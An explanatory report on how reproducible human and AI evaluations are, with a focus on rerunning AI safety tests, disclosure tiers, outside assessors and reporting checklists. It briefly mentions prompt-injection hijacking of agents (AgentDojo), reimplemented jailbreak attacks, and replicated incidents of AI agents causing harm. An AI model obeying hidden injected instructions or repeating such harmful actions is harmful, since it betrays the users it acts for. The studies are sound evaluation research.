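The ReproHum project set out to learn what makes human evaluations in language research repeatable. In these studies, people rate the output of language software, much as human graders rate a model's replies in a safety test. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. Removing unsuitable papers, including any that would cost over $2,000 to repeat, left 116. Fewer than 5% of those could be repeated from public information. In 59 papers, readers couldn't tell how many people had taken part.

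The team then emailed all 116 papers' authors. Only 39% replied, and many of them no longer had the details, most often because they had left a graduate position and the files were gone. In the end, the team had all the information it wanted for experiments in 15 papers (13%).

Even with the information, Belz and colleagues found bugs or other flaws in five of the six experiments they picked to repeat, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. They also kept learning by chance about steps that nobody had mentioned. The team gave up on repeating the studies as published and decided instead to correct and standardise each one, run the new version twice, and compare the two new results.

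ReproHum mostly measured whether a rerun was possible, while Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, measured whether it worked. Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, published from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the original code. An attempt usually counted as a success if it confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded. An earlier study that judged reproducibility only from papers' documentation estimated the rate at 26%. The two studies covered different papers, but a gap this large suggests that scores based on documentation are too low, because a skilled reader can fill in many missing details.

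Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper, ten of which were associated with success. Papers that specified their training settings succeeded more often, while papers that specified the computer hardware did not, so a checklist that gave both items equal weight would predict less well than it could. The strongest predictor was readability, which Raff defined as the number of readings needed to produce an implementation. That is close to measuring how difficult the rerun was, and a rater couldn't score it in advance.

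Help from the authors also mattered. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. The help itself may explain only part of the difference, because authors who answer email may also write better papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have been motivating. A rater can't tell from a report whether its authors will help or how long the second team will keep trying. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

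### Code in place of a description

Unlike Raff, who deliberately avoided the original studies' code, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used it wherever they could in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose 30 highly cited AI studies and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data. Whether the code was well documented or complete made no difference, but poor documentation of the data made failure more likely.

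Report B in the earlier example was like this. It scored 30% under STREAM but linked to everything a second team needed. Sharing code may not have caused all of the difference, since authors with solid results may be more willing to share. The percentages are also very rough because there were only 22 studies.

Researchers already use such rates as predictions. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) combined success rates from an earlier replication study with the documentation of 56,800 papers, and estimated that reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Nobody reran these papers, so the estimate is right only if papers with the same documentation can be reproduced about as often as in the earlier study. Using a checklist score to predict whether a safety evaluation can be rerun requires the same kind of assumption.

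### AI agents as the second team

With agents, researchers can attempt hundreds of reruns instead of a few dozen. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, they set in advance which result the agent had to reproduce, how close it had to get, and how much computing time it could use.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
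| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 33 | 15% |

Success again falls when the code is missing. But the best agent still failed on 59% of the papers in the top row, for which Salunkhe and colleagues had verified that everything necessary was available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents stopped early. None of the four agents used one of the strongest models of the time, and a better agent would presumably succeed on more of the same papers.

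An agent's failure to rerun an evaluation is weak evidence against the report. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) points out that developers have mostly trained agents on well-specified problems, while replication requires them to work out missing details. Success is stronger evidence in the report's favor, as long as the agent didn't copy the number from the paper, which the grader in *RECLAIM* scores as zero.

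*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) had an agent recompute 2,190 claims from 20 papers, many of them on cancer statistics, and counted the causes of failure. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on 3.5% and failed on 420.

| Cause of failure | Claims | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems with the data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Mistakes by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
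| Analysis not specified fully enough | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Other | 46 | 11.0% |

Better descriptions of the analysis would have prevented about one failure in nine, or more if poor reporting also caused some of the data problems. These failures occurred in attempts to reproduce an analysis. Rerunning a safety evaluation involves fewer problems with old datasets, but the model must still exist.

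*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gives more direct evidence on documentation because it compares two descriptions of the same work. For each of 15 papers, it gave one agent the usual PDF and code, and another a structured package that included more of the configuration. The success rate, weighted by difficulty, was 57.4% with the PDF and code and 64.4% with the package. The package did better on eight papers, worse on two, and the same on five. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time, so the benefit is plausible but not certain. Nearly all of the improvement came from the harder tasks, where success depended on settings that papers rarely report.

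In summer 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran the biggest exercise so far, a public challenge to reproduce papers from the ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. The true rate of conflict must be higher than 242 in 2,226, because a paper examined by only one team can't produce a conflict.

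Most of this work provides little evidence about tests of commercial models. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed paid APIs, to keep costs predictable, so they would have left out a typical safety evaluation of a commercial model. Reproducing one in the Hugging Face project would have been expensive, since according to its rules, model APIs are the real cost of reproducing some papers on agents.

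### Reruns of safety tests and commercial models

The few reruns that do involve commercial models have gone badly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) tried to reproduce software-engineering studies, 18 of them according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). Only five were fit for reproduction, and none of the five could be fully reproduced, even with up to 30 repetitions. Some of the papers had badges for their code and data, but the badges did not predict whether the results could be reproduced. Five studies are too few to identify a better predictor.

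Attempts to reproduce safety results have been more successful, though under looser definitions of success. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) had agents reimplement published jailbreak attacks, sometimes with a different grader. The reimplemented attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. Whether a difference of that size counts as agreement depends on how many requests each test used.

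*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) built 108 simulated replications from reports of incidents in which AI agents had done harm. Five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of them. For the other 51, agents read the transcripts and judged whether the model or the replication had prevented the harm. The team then reran these replications with older and weaker models, or with changes consistent with the report, which raised the number that reproduced the harm to 96 (89%). The reports behind the remaining 12 described the harmful command but little of what the agent had seen beforehand, so the team had to guess it.

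Those 12 failures are good evidence that missing context can prevent a rerun. The 89% is harder to use as evidence. Retrying until the harm occurs is a sensible way to show that it can occur, but a team that kept changing its setup until it matched a published refusal rate would learn almost nothing from the match.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, probably have the most experience of rebuilding AI evaluations from papers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes their first eight months, when the collection had just over 70 evaluations. Volunteers rewrite each test for Inspect, run leading models on part of it, and check that the scores are within 5% of the published ones. Larger gaps are "fairly common", because authors don't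 publish details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint that served the model. The original code also sometimes has bugs, and a rewrite might match the published score only if it copies them.

Some of the gaps may be due to chance. To save money, volunteers often run only 10–20% of the items, or as many as $100 will pay for. Suppose a model refuses the same 180 of 200 requests every time, and a volunteer tests a random 40. The volunteer's score will differ from the full-set score of 90% by more than five points about one time in seven.

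In August 2026, Qin and Tong examined a frozen version of Inspect Evals with 124 eligible evaluations for *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026). They asked whether someone could recompute an earlier published claim from the saved evidence, without running the model again. This was possible for 14 evaluations. In 47 of the others, the available evidence was not linked firmly enough to the claim. In 35, the results needed to compare the models were missing, and in nine, the grader model's decisions were missing.

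Many of those 110 evaluations have working code, so a second team could run them today. The team would get a new score, but without the original replies for comparison, it couldn't tell which requests had changed.

Even when the original results are still available, an unstated counting rule can change the conclusion. Qin and Tong recalculated results from AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Every row of the table uses the same replies, and lower scores are better.

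| Counting rule | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on the agent's usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Claude comes first under all three rules, but Gemini and GPT-4o mini swap places under the third. Qin and Tong consider the third rule disputable but accept the first two, and Gemini's score differs by nearly seven points even between those. A rerun with the right model, prompts and settings could therefore miss the published score just by using a different denominator. Claude would probably still come first in a rerun based on a fairly vague report.

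### Reports that are complete but wrong

Raters generally take a report's statements as true, but researchers who checked such statements in trial reports found many to be false. Wu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, phoned researchers who had described their trials as randomised and completed interviews about 2,235 trials. Only 207 (9%) had used an acceptable method. In 86% of cases the researchers had misunderstood what randomisation requires, and in 5% they had understood it and made the claim anyway.

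All of these papers would pass a checklist item that required authors only to say whether the trial was randomised. Fewer would pass one that required them to say how, since most of the papers didn't describe the method adequately. This is a good reason to require specifics. An author who has to write down the method may notice that it was wrong, and readers can catch the error if the author doesn't.

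Readers can also detect false statements from the reported numbers. If researchers assign 100 people to two groups by simple randomisation, the equivalent of tossing a coin for each person, they will get exactly 50 in each group only 8% of the time. A set of trials with too many equal groups therefore probably didn't all use that method. Raison, Giona and colleagues (2024), in *Quality in clinical research*, compared the group sizes in 148 surgical trials with those expected from simple randomisation and concluded that it was very unlikely (p < 0.0001) that all of the trials had randomised patients as reported. Because the test applies to the whole set, it doesn't show which trials misreported their method.

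Another method is to compare the paper with the plan. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) did this for 102 trials approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen, checking each publication's description of how the next assignment was concealed against the description in the protocol. A protocol records intentions, so it can't prove what happened either. AI evaluators have better evidence in the run logs, which recorded the actual token limit in Gringras's scaffold study. If the paper had given the planned limit, a rater would have marked the item as satisfied, and a second team would have unknowingly used the wrong setting.

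A correct report can also become useless later, for instance when the developer retires the model. A checklist score therefore needs a date.

### Testing a checklist against reruns

The direct way to find out how well a checklist predicts reruns is to score a set of evaluations and then try to rerun all of them, including the ones with poor scores. Suppose raters score 50 published safety evaluations and judge 20 of the reports complete. These are invented results:

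| | Rerun succeeds | Rerun fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete report | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Incomplete report | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Of the 20 evaluations with complete reports, 14 were rerun successfully, so a complete report has a predictive value of 70%. A second team wants this figure because it gives the chance that a rerun will succeed when the report is complete. Of the 20 successful reruns, 14 had complete reports, a sensitivity of 70%. Of the 30 failed reruns, 24 had incomplete reports, a specificity of 80%.

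Without the checklist, the team would expect a rerun to succeed 40% of the time (20/50). With it, they would expect success 70% of the time for a complete report and 20% for an incomplete one, so the checklist is clearly informative. But only 20 reports were complete, so the 95% confidence interval around the 70% is wide, from about 48% to 85%.

The predictive value of a complete report also depends on which evaluations are in the sample. Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only 10% of evaluations can be rerun, as might be true of private tests in model reports. Out of 1,000 evaluations, 100 can be rerun, and 70 of those have complete reports. Of the 900 that can't be rerun, 180 also have complete reports. So only 70 of the 250 evaluations with complete reports (28%) can be rerun. An auditor who validated a checklist on academic papers would badly overestimate how well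 it predicts whether evaluations in model reports can be rerun.

The definition of success matters just as much. In *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the best agent earned 59% of the available credit on 93 reproduction tasks but fully reproduced only 14% of them. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that the strongest models exactly matched over 40% of individual social-science estimates but had much more trouble getting whole tables and papers right.

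For a safety evaluation, a sensible definition of a successful rerun is that the two scores differ by no more than their stated uncertainty allows. In the earlier example of 200 requests with a 90% refusal rate, the permitted gap was 4.4 points with one run per request and 2.0 points with five. Even if every team rerunning an evaluation did everything correctly, a 95% limit would fail about one rerun in 20, or two or three of the 50. The rule is also too lenient for small tests. With 20 requests instead of 200, it would allow a gap of 14 points, and almost any result would count as a success. The study should therefore publish the permitted gap next to each result and exclude tests whose gap exceeds a set maximum.

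A few precautions would make the results more believable. The teams rerunning the evaluations shouldn't know the checklist scores, and they shouldn't see the published result until they have finished, because otherwise they may keep adjusting their setup until their result matches. They need a fixed budget of time and money. Two teams should attempt each evaluation, given how often the ICML teams disagreed. The study should record whether each rerun was impossible, gave a different score, or matched the published one. A missing prompt and a wrong temperature would both count as failures in the table above, but they call for different improvements to the report.

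If the model is gone, a team can still rerun the grading on saved outputs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did this by rerunning a benchmark's own checks on code that agents had submitted earlier.

Fifty evaluations would be too few to show which checklist items matter, since Raff needed 255 papers to test 26 features. A smaller experiment would start with evaluations that have complete reports and logs, hide one randomly chosen detail from each team rerunning one, and measure how much the score changed. Users' complaints also show which omissions stop people in practice. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that people had posted on GitHub after trying to run the code from machine-learning papers.

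Nobody appears to have published a validation study like this for safety evaluations. The reruns described above tested results or agents, and none compared its successes and failures with checklist scores for the original reports. Independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which argues that safety researchers should make it the default. Inspect Evals would be a good place to start a validation study, because volunteers have already tried to match the published scores of dozens of tests. Researchers could rate the original papers against a checklist and see whether scores from the complete papers were easier to match.

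## Details withheld for security or commercial reasons

Inspect Evals covers public tests, but outside teams can't get the questions, prompts or scaffold for many private tests of dangerous capabilities. Publishing those details can do harm. Clinical trials rarely have this problem. Publishing a drug's dose helps doctors and is unlikely to hurt anyone, so CONSORT can call for enough detail to replicate the treatment.

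Some test items would teach a dangerous skill if published. A question about a failed virology experiment, with its answer, is laboratory advice, and several hundred such questions and answers might make a useful manual. Publication can also draw attention to a kind of misuse few people had considered. McCaslin and colleagues call these two problems information hazards and attention hazards.

Publishing a test's questions and answers can also make the test less useful for later models, which may train on them and score well from memory. Publication still helps a team rerun the test on the original model, whose training is over.

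Developers also keep their elicitation methods private. A scaffold that gets the best performance from a model may be commercially valuable to a competitor, and one that improves results on a weapons test may also help a criminal use the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) identifies compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

### How secrecy can protect a weak test

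Readers can't tell whether a test was good if its details are withheld. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a private test of 40 biology questions. The questions may have been hard and the elicitation thorough, or the team may have asked the model 40 vague questions once each and had half of them refused. The report could be identical in both cases. The developer also chooses what to withhold, and it usually wants to release the model.

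Companies in other industries have abused this kind of control. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but they note that some model reports use modified versions of published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes.

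Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts in private because they have settled rules to check them against. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so a private verdict depends heavily on which expert gives it.

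Secrecy is much easier to justify for some details than for others. Publishing an answer key on growing viruses is dangerous whatever the model scored, while publishing a token limit hardly ever is. Elicitation methods are harder to decide on, because a rerun depends heavily on them and there are real reasons to protect them.

### Redacted samples and disclosure tiers

The simplest compromise is to publish one question with the dangerous part removed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for benchmarks and gives a virus's name as an example of what to remove. A redacted sample shows readers what kind of question the model was asked, but not whether the other questions were as good, because a developer can pick its best one.

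The Forum is an industry group of AI developers, and its brief sorts the details of biological evaluations into three tiers.

| Tier | Who gets the information | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, elicitation |
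| Private | The developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The Forum wants the methods and results of public benchmarks published in full. But with a private benchmark, a developer could follow the tiers exactly and still leave outsiders unable to rerun the evaluation, because it would share the scaffold only with trusted networks and the questions with even fewer people.

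Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation details made public, but too few agreed for the details to go in the public tier. The brief suggests publishing a more abstract version, such as the number of hours the team spent on elicitation. That would help a reader judge how hard the team tried, but it wouldn't give a second team enough information to rebuild the scaffold.

The tier can also depend on the result. If a test finds a serious weakness in a model that is not yet public, the Forum advises against naming the model. This is sensible security advice, but it means reassuring results will tend to be reported more fully than alarming ones, and an audit of published evaluations will mostly cover the reassuring ones.

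Some experts argued for more openness whenever a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. The public relies on such a claim, and explaining how a team failed to get dangerous help out of a model gives criminals little they can use. This seems right for prompts and scaffolds, but it doesn't apply to the answer key, which a person could learn from even if the model got every question wrong.

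STREAM instead lets the developer leave the sensitive detail out of the report, show it to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party, called an attestation. The withheld detail is then credited as if it were public. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria where they expect attestations to be necessary. Developers may also use them elsewhere if they reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest, a condition that fits dangerous questions better than trade secrets.

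### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An attestation requires an outsider with access, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expanded outside access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

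In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The detailed terms differ between assessors.

| Assessor | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the assessor can disclose anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
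| METR at Anthropic | Information in the predefined categories | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depend on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

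Apollo Research's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. The terms use "attestation" in nearly the opposite sense to STREAM. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

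Critics consider OpenAI's programme much narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

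Most of this work won't produce the kind of attestations STREAM needs, because the assessors are mainly pursuing their own questions. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That may reveal more about the model than checking an old test would, but it won't show whether a test in a model report can be rerun. Transluce's review comes closest to doing so. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, with transcripts from earlier runs. The public will get a redacted report, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full one.

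In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact this report as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a list of predefined categories. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't form their own without seeing it.

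A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the unredacted version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing information don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, at least about commercial secrets, because a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI models.

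Private access can also reveal that a public statement is too confident. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version that METR read was just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

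### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. SecureBio, a forum member, helped write it and groups its own commitments under five headings: access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

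Several of SecureBio's commitments would help a second team rerun its evaluations. Its reports state which evaluations it ran, what scaffolds, tools and other settings it used, and which model configurations it could use. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses whether it received funding. Developers see each report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they can't redact a result to conceal a model's performance. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether this materially affects the conclusions.

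SecureBio also protects its tests from leakage. It adds canary strings, which are distinctive text that makes leaked copies easier to find, and forbids developers from training on its questions. It shows some questions, the holdout set, to nobody outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. Suppose a model gets 70% on 100 shared questions and 50% on 100 equally hard holdout questions. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 13 points, so the model has probably seen some of the shared questions or very similar ones. With only 25 holdout questions, chance could produce a gap of up to about 22 points, so the same 20-point gap would be inconclusive.

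SecureBio reports only overall scores so that developers can't work out which questions to optimise for. This makes reruns harder to check, because a second team would want the result for each question. An independent party with access to both sets of results could compare them question by question and publish only how often they matched.

### What an attestation proves

The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party did. These are invented statements about the 200-request refusal test.

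| Statement | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| "We have seen the 200 requests." | The requests exist |
| "We hold the requests, prompts, settings and grader instructions, and they are sufficient to rerun the test." | This party could probably rerun the test |
| "We ran all 200 requests five times on the same model version. It refused 89.2%, against 90% in the report." | The result holds for this model and these requests |

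The gap in the last statement is 0.8 points, well within the 2.0 points that chance allows with five runs per request.

"Sufficient" in the middle statement is only a judgement. The ReproHum team, for example, kept finding unmentioned steps in experiments even after it had received all the information it asked for. A reader of the documents also can't tell whether they are accurate. An assessor who had read only Gringras's plan for the scaffold study could have attested in good faith to the wrong token limit.

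Even a successful rerun doesn't show that the test was good. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes between confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods, which are what a weak test needs.

Assessors' statements are often careful but rarely this specific about reruns. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material behind its conclusions, including five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". By this account, readers can follow METR's reasoning without the redacted material, but a rerun could still require details, such as a temperature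 setting, that don't affect a conclusion about risk.

An attestation for a rerun should name each withheld detail, the model version, the date, and what the assessor did with the material. It should also state how long the assessor will keep its access, because it can't rerun the evaluation after that access ends. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months.

### Scoring attested details separately

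An audit could label each detail "public", "attested" or "absent" and report the three counts separately. The table does this for two invented reports on biology tests, using the seven parts a rerun needs.

| Part | Report C | Report D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Public | Public |
| System prompt | Attested | Public |
| Test items | Attested | Attested |
| Sampling settings | Attested | Public |
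| Scaffold | Attested | Public |
| Grader | Attested | Public |
| Scoring rule | Public | Absent |
| Public details only | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Public and attested details | 7 of 7 (100%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Report C ranks above Report D if attested details count the same as public ones, and below it if they don't. The party that attested to Report C's details could rerun the test, while nobody could be sure of calculating Report D's score in the same way. But an outside team could learn much more from Report D, and could try the report's prompts, scaffold and grader on their own biology questions.

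A merged total also gives developers no reason to publish a part when an attestation would count the same. A developer that had published all seven parts could withdraw five, obtain an attestation for them, and still score 100%.

Auditors should also record the reason for each attestation. There is a good reason to withhold Report C's biology questions, and perhaps its scaffold, but disclosing its temperature setting seems unlikely to reveal anything dangerous or commercially secret. Auditors should use a separate column to record whether the independent party reran the test, because a rerun is evidence about the result rather than the quality of the report.

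## Whether requiring a checklist improves reporting

By the time an auditor scores a report, the team that wrote it may no longer have the missing details. Journals, conferences and governments can instead ask authors to complete a checklist before publication. Medical journals have done this since the 1990s, so most of the evidence on whether checklists improve reporting concerns clinical trials.

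### Journals that endorse CONSORT

More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review included 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It mainly compared trials in endorsing journals with trials in other journals, using 27 measures: the 22 items in the 2001 edition of CONSORT, four details about blinding, and a total score.

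Reporting was better in endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences were significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers chose. One of the five was the total score, and the table gives the other four, plus two items that showed no benefit. A ratio above 1 means that more trials in endorsing journals reported the item adequately.

| Item | Ratio (99% confidence interval) | Trials |
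| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealing the next assignment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 2,396 |
| How the team chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 1,843 |
| Method of generating the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 513 |
| Details of the treatment | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 638 |
| Eligibility criteria | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 683 |

If 30% of trials in other journals explained how they concealed the next assignment, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that about 54% did so in endorsing journals. That is a big improvement, but nearly half of the trials would still omit the information.

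The result for treatment details is the most relevant to AI evaluations, where the equivalent details are the prompts, tools and scaffold. Endorsement made no difference to this item. The narrow confidence interval suggests that most trials met it in both endorsing and non-endorsing journals, which would have left little room for improvement. But Hoffmann and colleagues later expanded this item into TIDieR. A requirement as loose as "describe the intervention" is easy to satisfy, so endorsing it may not change reporting much.

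None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals or papers to a checklist at random. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors, or attract authors who already write fuller reports. A separate comparison of the same journals before and after endorsement partly avoids this problem, but it has less data (fewer than five evaluations for 15 of the 27 measures), and reporting may have been improving anyway. Three of the five authors were on the CONSORT Group's executive, which they disclose.

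The review can't show what would happen if journals enforced the checklist. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. A journal that never read the completed checklists therefore counted the same as one that returned incomplete papers. Turner and colleagues couldn't separate the two because many journals didn't publish their editorial procedures. If enforcement works well and a recommendation alone does almost nothing, a mix of journals that enforce and journals that only recommend would show a modest average benefit, much like the one in the review.

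### The trend across 21,041 trials

The language-model audit by Srinivasan and colleagues covers a much longer period. Average adherence rose throughout, to about 45% in the 2000s (implied by the increase they report for the latest period) and 57.0% after 2010. Their automated rater missed some items, but this would create a rising trend only if it missed more of them in older papers.

Srinivasan and colleagues note that much of the improvement in reporting coincided with the release of the CONSORT checklist in 1996 and its revisions in 2001 and 2010. But trial registration and online supplements also arrived over the same decades, and the analysis has no comparison group of trials unaffected by CONSORT. The analysis is good evidence that reporting can improve a lot over 30 years, but weak evidence about how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

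Official oversight didn't guarantee more complete papers either. Among trials with registry records, those regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration reported 61.1% of items and the others 67.4%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter in practice. They suggest that regulators and journals make separate demands, so a company could give a regulator all the details of a trial without publishing them.

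### Comparing the ticks with the papers

Requiring authors to submit a checklist is the strongest form of endorsement in the Cochrane review. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) checked the accuracy of the checklists submitted with 12 trials, chosen at random from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLoS One*. These journals require a checklist and publish it with the paper.

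Six of the 12 trials needed a special version of CONSORT, for example because the researchers had assigned whole groups of people to treatments instead of individuals. None used it, although all the versions needed had been available for years. For the other six trials, Blanco and colleagues compared each checklist with its paper on six important items, such as randomisation, blinding and loss of participants, and only one paper matched its checklist on all six.

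In one mismatch, the team had ticked the checklist item on concealing the next assignment. The paper said that someone had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one "blindly" for each participant. That description doesn't explain how the team kept the assignments hidden, and a reader couldn't repeat the procedure from it.

With only 12 trials, the true share of fully consistent papers could be from about 1% to 35%. The standard was also strict, because a paper counted as only partly consistent if the information was present but not where the authors had said it was. Even so, the problems remained although all 12 papers had passed through journals that required a checklist.

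Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors misread the items. The item on blinding begins with "if done", which may lead authors whose trial was unblinded to think they can skip it. Editors and reviewers may also be reassured by a completed checklist and not compare it with the paper. Blanco and colleagues recommend that journals state who checks the answers, and that authors cite a section and paragraph, because page numbers change before publication.

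### Checklists at computing conferences

EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, published the checklists for its accepted 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main track and the rest in a secondary track, Findings. The checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "N/A". Five are general, such as whether the team ran computational experiments. The other 18 ask about details, including parameter settings and whether a result comes from one run or several.

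Authors who answer "no" to a detailed question that applies to their work are supposed to explain why. Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of the 2,074 explanations in the main track as inadequate because they were empty or shorter than about ten words. Length alone is too crude a test, since one of their own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail. The number of empty explanations, 213 or about 10%, is more reliable.

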